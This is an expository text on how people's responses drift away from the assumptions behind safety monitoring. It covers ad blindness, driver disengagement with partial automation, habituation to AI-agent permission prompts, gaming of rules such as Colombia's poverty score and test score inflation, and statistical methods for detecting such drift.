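Users of a search engine learn to ignore its ads if the ads are poor, an effect researchers call ads blindness. The change is small compared with seasonal swings and the effects of other updates to the system. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how they measured it at Google. They found it basically impossible to remove the other influences with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

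In an ordinary experiment, one group of users sees the current version of a page and another sees a new version. Any difference between the groups mixes the new version's immediate effect with whatever users have learned from it. Hohnhold and colleagues ran such experiments for months and then showed both groups the same page. This removed the immediate effect, so any remaining difference must come from what the groups saw earlier.

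That method gives a result only after the experiment ends. To follow the learning as it happened, they also showed B to a second group for one day at a time, redrawing the group each day from a large pool of users who otherwise saw A. Each day they could then compare users who had seen B for weeks with users who were new to it. The season and changes to the system affect both groups alike, so they cancel out.

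The comparison group serves as a fixed reference made up of current people instead of old data. An operator could do something similar with warnings by keeping a pool of people who rarely get them, but those people would go without warnings that might protect them.

Hohnhold and colleagues plotted how users' willingness to click shifted for each of ten changes to the system. In each case it approached a new level along a nearly exponential curve, and the same learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. This is good evidence for the shape in the earlier formula, at least for large groups of users, since they did not measure learning in individuals.

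Response did not always decline. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, an account of the same research, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report that users became more willing to click after seeing good advertisements, an effect they call ads sightedness. Both the decline and the increase depended on the quality of the advertisements users had previously seen or clicked. Partly because of these results, Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half.

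Most of the studies lasted about three months, so they could miss a slower change. Some companies keep comparison groups for much longer. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, describes a group of Facebook users whom the company exempts from its experimental changes so that it can measure the cumulative effect of those changes over time.

### Drivers and partial automation

Partial automation in cars controls speed and steering while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. The insurer-funded US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how drivers' attention changes as they get used to this automation. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in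 its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. Instruments recorded whether drivers had their hands on the wheel and whether they were using electronic devices.

According to the corrected results in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers in the study were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

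These ratios are large, but a safety argument needs the rates themselves. A 17-fold rise could mean that hands-off driving rose from 0.1% to 1.7% of the time, or from 3% to 51%. A tolerance expressed in percentage points might cover the first rise but not the second. The main comparison also uses only an early and a late part of the month, so it cannot show whether the change was levelling off.

A follow-up, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, applied the same analysis to groups of 10, 10 and 9 drivers and compared the first two weeks with the later ones. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that all three groups were more distracted when using the technology. But the tendency to multitask grew over time only for some drivers, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation's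 version of the release. A separate part of the research looked at how drivers adjust to the car's reminders to pay attention.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve each action. Users can also let it proceed without asking, so the share of sessions in which they do is a rough measure of how little they supervise it.

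The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports data that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the AI agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer checking each step in advance and instead intervening when something went wrong.

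Anthropic described the shift as gradual and said it suggests that trust builds steadily (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026, as republished by The Greek Courier). It added that some users may just be changing the default setting to suit preferences they already had. People who give up on the program early never reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group may also have been more trusting from the start.

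According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests concern routine commands. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, so they do not approve everything.

In a controlled test, a research vendor replaced one request in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The danger was as clear late in a session as early on, so the decline looks like habituation.

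These results call for some caution because Anthropic published them to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between testers, not a change within one person. If people who click quickly get through more requests, the late group would contain more of these people.

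The starting level is as much of a problem for a safety argument as the decline. A rate of 17% early in a session already contradicts any argument that assumes a person reviews each command and stops the dangerous ones.

Users' settings change over months. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a request, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. That is about 0.14 points a day, 14 times the slope of the running example. With many users, a weekly comparison would easily detect this growth.

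### Habituation and warranted trust

Responding less to a repeated signal can be the right decision. *Habituation as optimal filtering* gives the example of the sensitive plant *Mimosa*, which closes its leaflets when something touches them but reopens them during rain, despite the constant impacts. Closed leaflets interfere with photosynthesis, so the plant should close them only in response to a real threat. A doctor who dismisses an alert about a drug that the patient has taken safely for years may be making a similarly sound judgement.

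A heed rate does not show whether people are ignoring false alarms or genuine warnings. Suppose 15% of the warnings in the running example are false alarms, and that people at first heed 90% of both genuine and false warnings. With experience, they learn to recognise the false alarms and ignore all of them, while heeding 92% of the genuine warnings. The overall rate falls to 78%, below the 80% that the safety argument requires, even though people are responding better to real hazards than before.

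Changing only a signal's appearance can help separate habituation from warranted trust. A new colour gives no information about the risk, so if people respond more, their earlier inattention was probably not a judgement about risk. In the study by Vance and colleagues, students whose warnings kept changing ended 21 points above the others, which is good evidence of habituation. The 11-point decline in their own responses is harder to interpret. The researchers had checked that the apps were safe, so students who ignored a warning came to no harm, and some may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter.

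Another way is to measure responses only where the correct response is known, as the vendor did with its dangerous commands. This test is more useful for a safety argument because it measures the behaviour the argument depends on. It also covers trust that is warranted on average but dangerous in rare cases. If one warning in a thousand signals a real hazard, a person who ignores every warning is right 999 times but misses the hazard.

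Published research on alert fatigue rarely makes this distinction. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Only three reported whether clinicians' decisions to override alerts were appropriate. Ray and colleagues recommend defining alert fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. That amounts to monitoring against a fixed reference, but it also requires someone to judge which responses were appropriate.

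## How people learn to game a rule

Learned gaming is people's growing skill at getting a favourable result from a rule without having the quality its designers want to measure. Habituation makes people respond less to a signal, but people who game a rule keep responding and get better at giving the response it rewards. Unlike habituation, gaming requires people to first find out what the rule rewards. How quickly that knowledge spreads largely determines whether a detector can catch the change.

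### When gaming pays

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes gaming as a contest between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects people according to their measured features. Contestant knows the classifier and can then change those features at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance gains 2. A rejected person therefore games the rule only if the cheapest change that leads to acceptance costs less than 2.

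"Strategic Classification" gives the example of the number of books in a family's home, which correlates strongly with a child's success at school. If a school used that number for admissions, parents could buy an attic full of unread books. Suppose the school admits families with at least 100 books, admission is worth 2 units to a family, and each extra book costs 0.05 units. Buying 39 books is then worthwhile and buying 40 is not, so families with 61 to 99 books all buy enough to reach 100. The school can allow for this by raising the cut-off to 140, since only families that started with more than 100 books will find it worth reaching.

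The higher cut-off depends on an assumption about how people will respond, specifically what a book costs them. If that cost falls to 0.04, families that started with only 91 books can profitably reach 140, and the school starts admitting people it meant to reject, even though its rule hasn't changed.

### Why the total can change slowly

In this model, everyone knows the rule and responds at once, so publishing it causes abrupt drift. In practice, the share of people gaming the rule can rise gradually, even though each person either games it or doesn't.

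Gaming spreads gradually partly because its cost falls over time. Suppose people's costs of gaming are spread evenly between 1.9 and 11.9, and the 1% with a cost below 2 game the rule. Each time the cost falls by 0.1 for everyone, another 1% start to game. Knowledge also takes time to spread, and people copy what they have seen work. When copying drives the spread, gaming follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first because there are few people to copy and slowly at the end because few are left who would benefit.

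In the running example, suppose the operator starts to reward people for heeding warnings, and some learn to produce a response that counts without acting on the warning. The share of warnings that get such a response rises from 1% to 20% over two years:

g(t) = 21% / (1 + e^(−0.0576 × (t − 52))),

where t is in weeks and 21% is the ceiling. In the early weeks, each person who games brings in about one more every 17 weeks.

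The curve is steepest in week 52, when the share is 10.5% and rises by 0.30 points a week. Even if the operator could recognise every gamed response, the share measured from a week's 7,000 warnings would have a standard error of 0.37 points, and the difference between two weeks would have a standard error of 0.52 points. A detector that compares each week with the one before, and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds three standard errors, would have less than a 1% chance of raising one that week. Over the two years it would raise about 0.6 alarms on average, compared with 0.14 if nobody learned to game the rule.

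If people never act on the warnings they game, the true heed rate falls below 80% in week 57, when they game about 12% of warnings. The weekly comparison has only about a one-in-three chance of giving any alarm by then. Comparing each week with the 1% measured at verification would typically give an alarm around week 6.

These figures assume independent responses. If instead each person gets ten warnings a week and games either all of them or none, and different people get warnings each week, the standard error of the weekly difference rises to about 1.6 points, more than five times the steepest weekly change.

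### Models of a population that reacts gradually

Researchers who study predictions that alter their own outcomes first assumed that people adapt to a new model immediately. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020), Brown, Hod and Kalemaj instead let the data in each round depend on both the current classifier and the previous round's data. They did this to capture gradual adaptation, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026).

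They give two examples that bear on speed. In the first, the population consists of k equal groups that learn about changes at different rates, so one group responds to the current classifier, another to the previous one, and so on. The other is geometric decay:

d_t = (1 − δ) × d_{t−1} + δ × D(θ_t).

Here d_t is the data distribution in round t, θ_t is the classifier, and D(θ_t) is the distribution that would result if everyone fully responded to θ_t. In each round the population moves a fraction δ of the remaining distance toward D(θ_t).

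Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, derive the same kind of movement from the penalties spammers face when they change a message to get past a filter. There is a long-term penalty, with weight α, for departing from the original message and a short-term penalty, with weight β, for changing its current form. In each round, the spammer covers a fraction δ = α/(α + β) of the remaining distance. If the short-term penalty has nine times the weight of the long-term one, that fraction is a tenth.

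The speed of adaptation and the shape of the change are inputs to these models, and both strongly affect detection. The table compares several ways the gamed share could rise from 1% to about 20% within two years, using the same weekly comparison of 7,000 warnings.

| How the population responds | Largest weekly rise | When it happens | Rise in standard errors | Chance of an alarm that week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
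| Everyone at once | 19 points | First week | 39 | Nearly 100% |
| Three equal groups, eight months apart | 6.3 points | Three separate weeks | 10 or more | Nearly 100% |
| Geometric decay, 99% complete in 104 weeks | 0.82 points | First week | 4.1 | 87% |
| S-curve | 0.30 points | Week 52 | 0.6 | 0.8% |
| 104 equal groups, one a week | 0.18 points | Every week | 1.0 at most | 2.5% at most |

Geometric decay is fastest at the start, just after the rule changes, when operators are most likely to be watching. Gaming that spreads by copying follows an S-curve, which is fastest a year later. Testing a detector on simulated geometric decay would therefore overstate how well it detects this kind of gaming.

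Brown and colleagues also prove that an institution that keeps retraining on the latest data will settle on a stable classifier if ε × (1 + β/γ) is below 1. Here ε measures how strongly the new distribution depends on the previous one and on the classifier, while β and γ describe the curvature of the loss function. Because β is at least as large as γ, ε must be below one half. Under geometric decay, ε is at least 1 − δ, so between retrainings the population must cover more than half of the remaining distance. With the geometric decay in the table, the institution would have to wait at least 16 weeks between retrainings. Retraining more often might still work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

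Izzo and colleagues avoid the wait by using recent rounds to estimate where the population will end up. In simulations, their method stayed close to the best possible result even when the population needed 64 rounds to settle and the method had only 50. The method assumes that, for any fixed model, the population settles in one place, and Izzo and colleagues argue that people have no reason to change once they get the result they want. This argument is plausible for a single known trick, but less so if people keep discovering new ones.

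*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops the assumption about speed and lets the data depend in any way on all the models deployed so far. It examines whether some fixed model would have predicted the resulting data better, not how far people have moved since verification. All of these results are mathematical or come from simulations. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed response function exists.

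### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombia began using a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100 to decide who qualified for welfare programmes, above all subsidised health insurance. Municipalities interviewed families, and a computer program calculated the score from their answers. Urban families qualified with a score of 47 or below. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) studied about 18 million urban records from 1994 to 2003.

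Some time after July 1997, the government gave municipal officials the formula for the score. Camacho and Conover estimated how sharply the number of people at each score dropped just above 47 in each year.

| Year | Size of the drop at 47 | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 0.033 | |
| 1995 | 0.080 | +0.047 |
| 1996 | 0.080 | 0 |
| 1997 | 0.024 | −0.056 |
| 1998 | 0.868 | +0.844 |
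| 1999 | 1.209 | +0.341 |
| 2000 | 1.422 | +0.213 |
| 2001 | 1.683 | +0.261 |
| 2002 | 1.565 | −0.118 |
| 2003 | 1.547 | −0.018 |

Up to 1997 the drop is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Camacho and Conover (2011) reasonably call its emergence sudden, but it took three more years to reach its full size. About half of the increase came in the first year and the rest in smaller steps. One would expect this if publishing the formula made cheating easy and officials then needed time to learn how to use it, though the figures can't prove that explanation.

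Other evidence supports manipulation. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which gave people no reason to cheat, showed no drop at 47. Where mayoral elections were more competitive, and each extra vote was therefore worth more to the people in power, the drop was larger, but only in the six months before an election. Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed.

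The people who gamed this rule were mostly officials, not the families it scored. Using this case to test a model of how applicants respond to a welfare rule would have meant comparing the model mostly with officials' behaviour.

### When a cut-off exposes gaming

Colombia's data suggest an objection to the S-curve arithmetic. Gaming may change an average slowly, but it can leave a sharp trace in one part of the data, and a test of that part will detect it.

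When a rule has a known cut-off, counting the cases on each side of it can reveal gaming that barely changes the average. Suppose an agency scores 20,000 families a year and the cut-off is 47. The scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and about 400 families fall on each whole score near the cut-off. Officials take three points off a quarter of the scores between 48 and 50. This changes 300 families' scores and lowers the average by 0.045 points, less than half of its standard error of 0.11. But 1,500 families now score 45 to 47, and only 900 score 48 to 50. Chance alone would produce a difference with a standard deviation of about 49, so the difference of 600 is about 12 standard deviations.

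Such a test needs no past baseline, because it compares neighbouring scores in the same year. The difference is the same size whether officials took one year or ten to reach this level of gaming, so slow growth doesn't hide it. In this example, the difference would reach three standard deviations once officials had moved about 74 families.

The agency could also monitor the share of families that qualify. If a fifth qualified before, the manipulation would raise the share by 1.5 percentage points, about five standard errors above a known baseline. But a recession or interviewing in poorer neighbourhoods could also raise it. Colombia had a recession in 1999, and Camacho and Conover had to rule out both explanations, though neither would be likely to produce a sharp drop exactly at 47.

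The test works because officials knew the exact rule. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, people with full information make the easiest change that gets them accepted, so they cluster just past the cut-off. Those who don't know the cut-off may overshoot it and spread out. Officials may also have other reasons to enter scores well below it. Camacho and Conover found one municipality that recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31. These records add nothing to the drop at 47. Camacho and Conover found them by searching for families with nearly identical answers, which identified about 415,000 suspicious records, 97% of them below the cut-off.

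Gaming doesn't always involve the cut-off. Before officials had the formula, many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities carried out more interviews around elections. The increase was visible in the interview dates, but the scores around 47 looked normal.

Colombia introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept its formula secret. Secrecy makes it harder to aim just past a cut-off, but people still have a reason to game the rule. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 paper by Bottia and colleagues that documents manipulation by individuals under the new system.

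### School tests and the drop on an unfamiliar test

High-stakes tests, whose results have consequences for schools or pupils, give teachers a reason to prepare pupils for one particular test. If the preparation teaches the format and the usual questions more than the subject, scores rise faster than knowledge, which researchers call score inflation. Inflated scores may not bunch at a cut-off, because any pupil's score can rise.

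In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) looked for score inflation by giving pupils tests their teachers had not prepared them for. According to the abstract, the data came from the third grade of a large, high-poverty urban district.

*The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a study in which pupils took another version of their district's high-stakes test, a different standardised test the district had used in the past, or a new test that covered the same objectives with different question formats. The researchers also gave the new test and the high-stakes test to pupils in Colorado, who were equally unfamiliar with both, and used the results to put the two on the same scale. Without this step, a lower score could have meant only that the new test was harder. In mathematics, scores were eight months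 of schooling lower on the other standardised test than on the high-stakes test, and seven months lower on the new one.

A difference of seven or eight months is most of a school year, but the district's own results could not have revealed it. A monitor of those results would have recorded good scores, which people are less likely to investigate than a decline. The unfamiliar tests measured the accumulated difference all at once, so it didn't matter how slowly it had built up. In that respect they served as a fixed reference, although nobody had measured these pupils before the gaming began.

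*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critical article, calls the empirical support for score inflation "less than abundant" and objects that this study covered one unidentified district and unidentified tests. Without those names, the result is hard to check. The study also made its comparison at a single point in time, so it gives no rate of drift. But other evidence also suggests that scores were inflated. Linn, Graue and Sanders concluded in 1990 that the gains states and districts reported were larger than they could corroborate with the National Assessment, a secure test that schools could not prepare for in the same way.

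### Drivers and attention reminders

Some cars with partial automation remind drivers to pay attention, and drivers can learn what makes the reminder stop. IIHS and the AgeLab studied 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month. They counted first reminders, escalated warnings and the emergency slowdowns that follow if a driver still doesn't respond.

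Carsifu's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* reports that the drivers covered more than 19,300 km with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel. Quartz reports that first reminders rose by 26% between the first and fourth weeks, while escalations fell by 64%. Only 16 alerts locked the driver out of the system.

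Escalations fell, but drivers were not paying more attention. CarExpert's *Study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction* reports that they looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often during the alerts and in the ten seconds before and after them. With experience, they also took their hands off again sooner after an alert stopped. In a safety argument that relied on drivers responding to reminders, the fall in escalations would look like good news.

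Gaming left a local trace here too, but it was local in time rather than in a score. Detecting it requires a camera or sensor that records what drivers do in the seconds around each alert, because a log of alerts and responses wouldn't contain it.

The log would show the rise in first reminders, but comparing each week with the one before would probably miss it. If drivers covered the same distance each week and reminders rose steadily, the increase would be about 8% a week. If the 3,858 warnings were independent events, that increase would be about 1.7 standard errors, and each comparison would have roughly a 10% chance of raising an alarm. The difference between the first week and the fourth would be about five standard errors. The true uncertainty is larger because there were only 14 drivers, who probably differ a lot.

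### Words that give away AI-written text

Text detection is an example of what can happen when researchers publish the signs they look for. In March and April 2024, several papers listed words that ChatGPT uses more often than people do, such as "delve", "intricate" and "pivotal". Geng and Trotta then counted words in the abstracts of 1,294,653 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv from 2018 to 2024 (*Human-LLM Coevolution*, 2025).

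The best-known words that ChatGPT favours began to appear less often in April 2024. Others, such as "significant" and "additionally", kept rising, while "is" and "are", which ChatGPT uses less than people do, kept falling. Geng and Trotta suggest that authors kept using AI but removed the words with a bad reputation. They note that their earlier paper, which had pointed out "significant", had 11 citations, while the two papers behind the best-known lists had 87 and 58.

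Avoiding the words takes very little effort. Geng and Trotta asked a language model to revise abstracts without using four listed words, and that instruction alone made the words rarer but didn't eliminate them. In the terms of strategic classification, once authors knew the list, the benefit of avoiding the words outweighed the effort for almost anyone who wanted to avoid suspicion.

The models may also have changed. Leiter and colleagues attribute the decline to OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline would then have started later than it did, which is a reasonable argument about why it began but not about why it continued. *Beyond Via* (2026) finds that newer language models have also stopped using "delve" and "intricate". Word counts in abstracts from 2024 onwards therefore mix authors' adaptation with changes in the tools, and cannot separate the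 two.

A monitor that used "delve" to estimate how many abstracts AI had helped to write would have been wrong in either case. Its estimate would have fallen from April 2024, and an operator could have concluded that authors were giving up AI. The statistic did change fairly abruptly, but in the wrong direction. The trace disappeared because people had learned about it, unlike in Colombia, where officials created a trace after learning the rule.

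Longer word lists are probably harder to evade. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes how Kobak and colleagues used hundreds of style-related words in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts to estimate the minimum share of abstracts that AI had processed. Geng and Trotta recommend tracking common words, because authors are less likely to notice them. This works for estimating AI use across a large collection but not for judging one short text, and it depends on authors still not noticing. The use of common words also changes gradually, so a monitor that compares one month with the next would have trouble detecting the change.

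## Changes in behaviour that do not show in the monitored statistic

Most of the declines described so far changed the monitored statistic, so a longer window or a fixed reference would have caught them sooner. But a model of behaviour can also become wrong while the statistic stays the same. Changing the threshold doesn't help in that case, because the statistic never moves towards it. The operator has to measure something else, and the right measurement depends on why the statistic stayed flat.

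### Changes that cancel out

In the version of the running example where 60% of warnings are urgent, people heed 98% of urgent warnings and 78% of routine ones, so the overall heed rate is 90%. Suppose people become less careful with urgent warnings and more careful with routine ones, and the two rates move to 94% and 84%. The overall rate is still 90%, and people still ignore 100 warnings a day, but 36 of those are now urgent, compared with 12 before.

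Monitoring a classifier's errors wouldn't reveal the change either. A classifier built on the verified rates would predict that people heed every warning, since both probabilities are above one half. It would make 100 errors a day both before and after the change.

*Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring how wrong the classifier is rather than how often it is wrong. Its prediction uncertainty index is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the outcome that occurred. In the example, an ignored urgent warning scores 0.98 and an ignored routine one scores 0.78. The number of 0.98 scores therefore triples when the number of ignored urgent warnings triples.

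Lu and colleagues prove that if two windows of data have the same histogram of this index, with the correct predictions grouped in one bin, they also have the same error rate. But windows with the same error rate can have different histograms. In their example, half the cases in the first window score above 0.9 and half score 0.1 or less, while in the second window half score between 0.8 and 0.9 and half between 0.1 and 0.2. A two-class classifier is wrong half the time in both.

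The histogram contains all the information in the error rate and sometimes more. That doesn't establish Lu and colleagues' conclusion that the index always outperforms error-based measures. Their detector, PUDD, compares two histograms with a chi-square test, and a test for many kinds of change is less sensitive to any single kind. If only the error rate changes, a test with five degrees of freedom needs about 60% more data than a test of the error rate alone (for a 5% false-alarm probability and an 80% chance of detection).

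PUDD also groups the data the opposite way from the theorems, putting all the errors in one bin and dividing up the correct predictions. In the example with urgent warnings, most of the evidence is in the errors. Comparing one day before the change with one day after adds about 17 to the chi-square statistic if the errors are binned by score, but only about 1.4 if they are all in one bin. PUDD would therefore need roughly 12 times as much data for the same evidence.

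Lu and colleagues compared PUDD with seven older detectors on eight datasets and three classifiers. PUDD gave the highest accuracy in 17 of the 24 combinations when the classifier kept training and in 15 when it retrained only after an alarm. But they ran PUDD with three thresholds and counted a win if any of them came first. No single threshold came first in more than eight combinations. The gains were also uneven. On the electricity data, PUDD reached 74.9% with a neural network, against 72.3% for the best older detector, but with a decision tree it reached 73.9%, against 74.8% for DDM.

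These figures measure accuracy after retraining, not how soon an alarm came or whether it was correct, so they don't test the title's claim of early detection. The drifts added to the SEA, Sine and Mixed datasets were sudden. PUDD discards old data after each alarm, so its reference moves. Its threshold applies to each pair of windows, not to the whole stream, so it doesn't set an overall false-alarm rate. The index is more useful for a safety argument than the detector, because an operator could compare the index's current histogram with the one recorded at verification.

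*Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (2020) describes fitting a model once and never updating it, so that small and gradual drift is easier to detect. The monitor tracks the score vector, the direction in which each new case would push the model's parameters. In a logistic model of whether people heed a warning, with one parameter for the overall level and one for urgency, the overall part of the score is the number of warnings heeded minus the number expected. In the example, it stays at zero. The urgency part is the same difference for urgent warnings only, and it falls to −24 a day, about seven times its daily standard deviation of 3.4.

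### Why a model's loss is a poor guide to drift

Many detectors monitor errors because they were mostly built to decide when to retrain a model, and monitoring errors is justified for that purpose under certain conditions. A model's loss measures its average error, and the optimal loss is the lowest that any model of the same type could achieve on the same data. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the optimal loss stays constant, and the training method finds the best model when given enough data, the old model's loss rises if and only if retraining would help.

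If the optimal loss changes, the rule fails in both directions. Suppose a fifth of warnings come at night, and people heed 80% of warnings at every hour. A model that always predicts "heeded" is wrong 20% of the time, and no model can do better. Later, people heed every daytime warning and ignore every one at night. The overall heed rate is still 80% and the model is still wrong 20% of the time, but a model that used the hour would now make no errors.

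Conversely, suppose the heed rate falls from 80% to 70% at every hour. The model's error rises to 30%, although "heeded" is still the best prediction. This is a false alarm for someone deciding whether to retrain, but an operator whose safety argument needs a heed rate of 80% would want it.

Hinder and colleagues also tested eight types of classifier on 11 datasets, adding controlled changes to each. Changing only the inputs, and not the response to each input, significantly reduced accuracy in nearly every case. A rise in errors is therefore weak evidence that people respond differently, because their circumstances may have changed instead. A later survey, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), concludes that loss-based methods are reasonable for deciding when to update a model but not suitable in general for monitoring.

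### Averages that hide groups

An average can stay steady because its components are steady, and still mislead an operator about what will happen next. Suppose users heed 90% of warnings in their first six months and 70% after that, whether through habituation or for some other reason. Nobody leaves, everyone gets the same number of warnings, and the number of users doubles every six months. At any moment, half the users have been there for more than six months, so the average heed rate is 80%.

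The average heed rate stays at 80% for as long as the growth in users lasts. The mix of new and experienced users is constant, and so is the behaviour of each group. Nothing is drifting, so even a perfect drift detector would raise no alarm. Yet each person's heed rate falls by 20 points within six months of joining, and no group's rate matches the average.

When growth stops, the newcomers become experienced users and nobody replaces them.

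| Months after growth stops | Share of users past six months | Average heed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 56% | 78.8% |
| 2 | 63% | 77.4% |
| 3 | 71% | 75.9% |
| 4 | 79% | 74.1% |
| 5 | 89% | 72.2% |
| 6 | 100% | 70.0% |

A safety argument that needed an average of 75% would fail after about three and a half months. Ignoring noise, a CUSUM with a fixed reference of 80% and the usual settings would signal after about five weeks, so the operator would get some warning. But if the argument needed 75% from every group of users, it had been wrong since the first users passed six months, even while the average was steady.

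Turnover can hold the average up as well as growth. If the number of users is constant but half of all newcomers leave within six months, the average is still 80%. An improvement that persuaded people to stay longer would then lower the average heed rate. Faster growth can also hide a real decline. If the number of users began to triple every six months instead of doubling, experienced users would make up a third of all users, and their heed rate could fall to 60% while the average stayed at 80%.

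The operator needs to record how long each person has used the system and keep a separate rate for each level of experience. They can then use those rates, with the joining and leaving figures, to predict the fall in the table before it begins.

### When only part of the data changes

Drift can be confined to one group, and Aguiar and Cano (2024), in *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, tested how much harder that makes it to detect. They generated 2,760 artificial streams of 100,000 cases each, with two to ten classes. Local drift changed less than half of a class's distribution, while global drift changed all of it. The detectors monitored the errors of a Hoeffding tree, and an alarm counted as correct if it came within 5,000 cases of the drift.

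The table shows the share of drifts that five of the detectors caught when a single class was affected. The last column is an estimate of the share that false alarms alone would catch, assuming they come at random moments and as often as Aguiar and Cano found in streams without drift.

| Detector | Local drift | Global drift | Expected from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 22% | 39% | 17% |
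| Page-Hinkley | 64% | 76% | 46% |
| KSWIN | 32% | 34% | 40% |
| HDDM | 67% | 69% | 88% |
| DDM | 5% | 6% | 13% |

ADWIN and Page-Hinkley clearly did worse on local drift than on global drift, and ADWIN barely beat chance on local drift. Both also took longer to detect it. ADWIN needed 2,728 cases on average to signal a local drift and 1,909 to signal a global one. The other three detectors did no better than chance on either kind. The estimate of chance performance is probably somewhat high, because false alarms tend to come in clusters, but it shows that a detection rate of 67% can mean very little.

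Dilution explains most of the difference. Suppose the 1,000 daily warnings in the running example are split evenly among 100 sites, ten to each, and the heed rate at one site falls from 90% to 50%. The overall rate falls by 0.4 points, to 89.6%. That is less than the CUSUM's allowance of 0.47 points, so the chart would signal only about once every eight weeks, as calculated earlier. A chart for that site alone would be much noisier, with a daily standard deviation of 9.5 points, but the 40-point fall is 4.2 times that, so the chart would signal in about two days.

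Keeping 100 charts produces more false alarms. If each chart gave one every 940 days, the operator would get one about every nine days. To bring the total back to one in 940 days, the threshold for each chart would have to rise from 5 standard deviations to about 9.6, which delays the alarm at the failing site from two days to three. The extra day matters little when the fall is large, but a slow local decline would take much longer to show. These figures are rough because they treat ten warnings a day as normally distributed.

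The charts work only for groups that someone thought to define. If the decline affects people who work nights at small sites and have used the system for more than a year, charts by site, by shift and by experience may each dilute it.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A warning system might predict which warnings people will ignore and have a supervisor phone them. If the phone call works, people heed those warnings and the prediction looks wrong. Perdomo and colleagues gave such cases a general theory in 2020 under the name performative prediction. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, restate its definitions. If D(θ) is again the distribution of data that results from deploying a model θ, the performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data it brings about:

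Risk(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Each time an institution retrains, it picks the model that does best on the data its last model produced. If repeated retraining settles on one model, that model is performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data it gives rise to. It need not be the performatively optimal model, which has the lowest performative risk.

At a stable point, predictions match outcomes as well as they can and retraining changes nothing, so an error monitor detects nothing. But the match depends on the action that follows the prediction. Suppose supervisors phone more people when the predicted heed rate θ is low, so that the actual rate is 120% − 0.5θ. If the first prediction is 90%, retraining moves it to 75%, then 82.5%, then 78.75%, and it eventually settles at 80%, where it equals the actual rate.

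Suppose people become less willing, so that the rate is 10 points lower for any given amount of phoning. Supervisors make more calls, and the measured rate settles at 73.3%, a fall of only 6.7 points. The extra calls hide a third of the decline, which would show in the statistic if they stopped.

### Monitoring clinical risk models

Hospitals have this problem with models that predict a patient's risk so that staff can reduce it. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) gives the example of TREWS, an early-warning system for sepsis. It estimates a patient's probability of developing septic shock under standard care alone. Clinicians then treat many patients with high estimates, so nobody finds out what would have happened to them under standard care.

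Extra treatment can hide a rise in patients' risk. In a hypothetical group, 40% of patients would develop septic shock under standard care, and extra treatment halves that risk. If clinicians treat 80% of the group, 24% develop septic shock (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 20%). Later the risk under standard care rises to 48%, perhaps because patients arrive sicker, and clinicians treat everyone. The rate is still 24%, but the model now underestimates the risk under standard care by 8 points.

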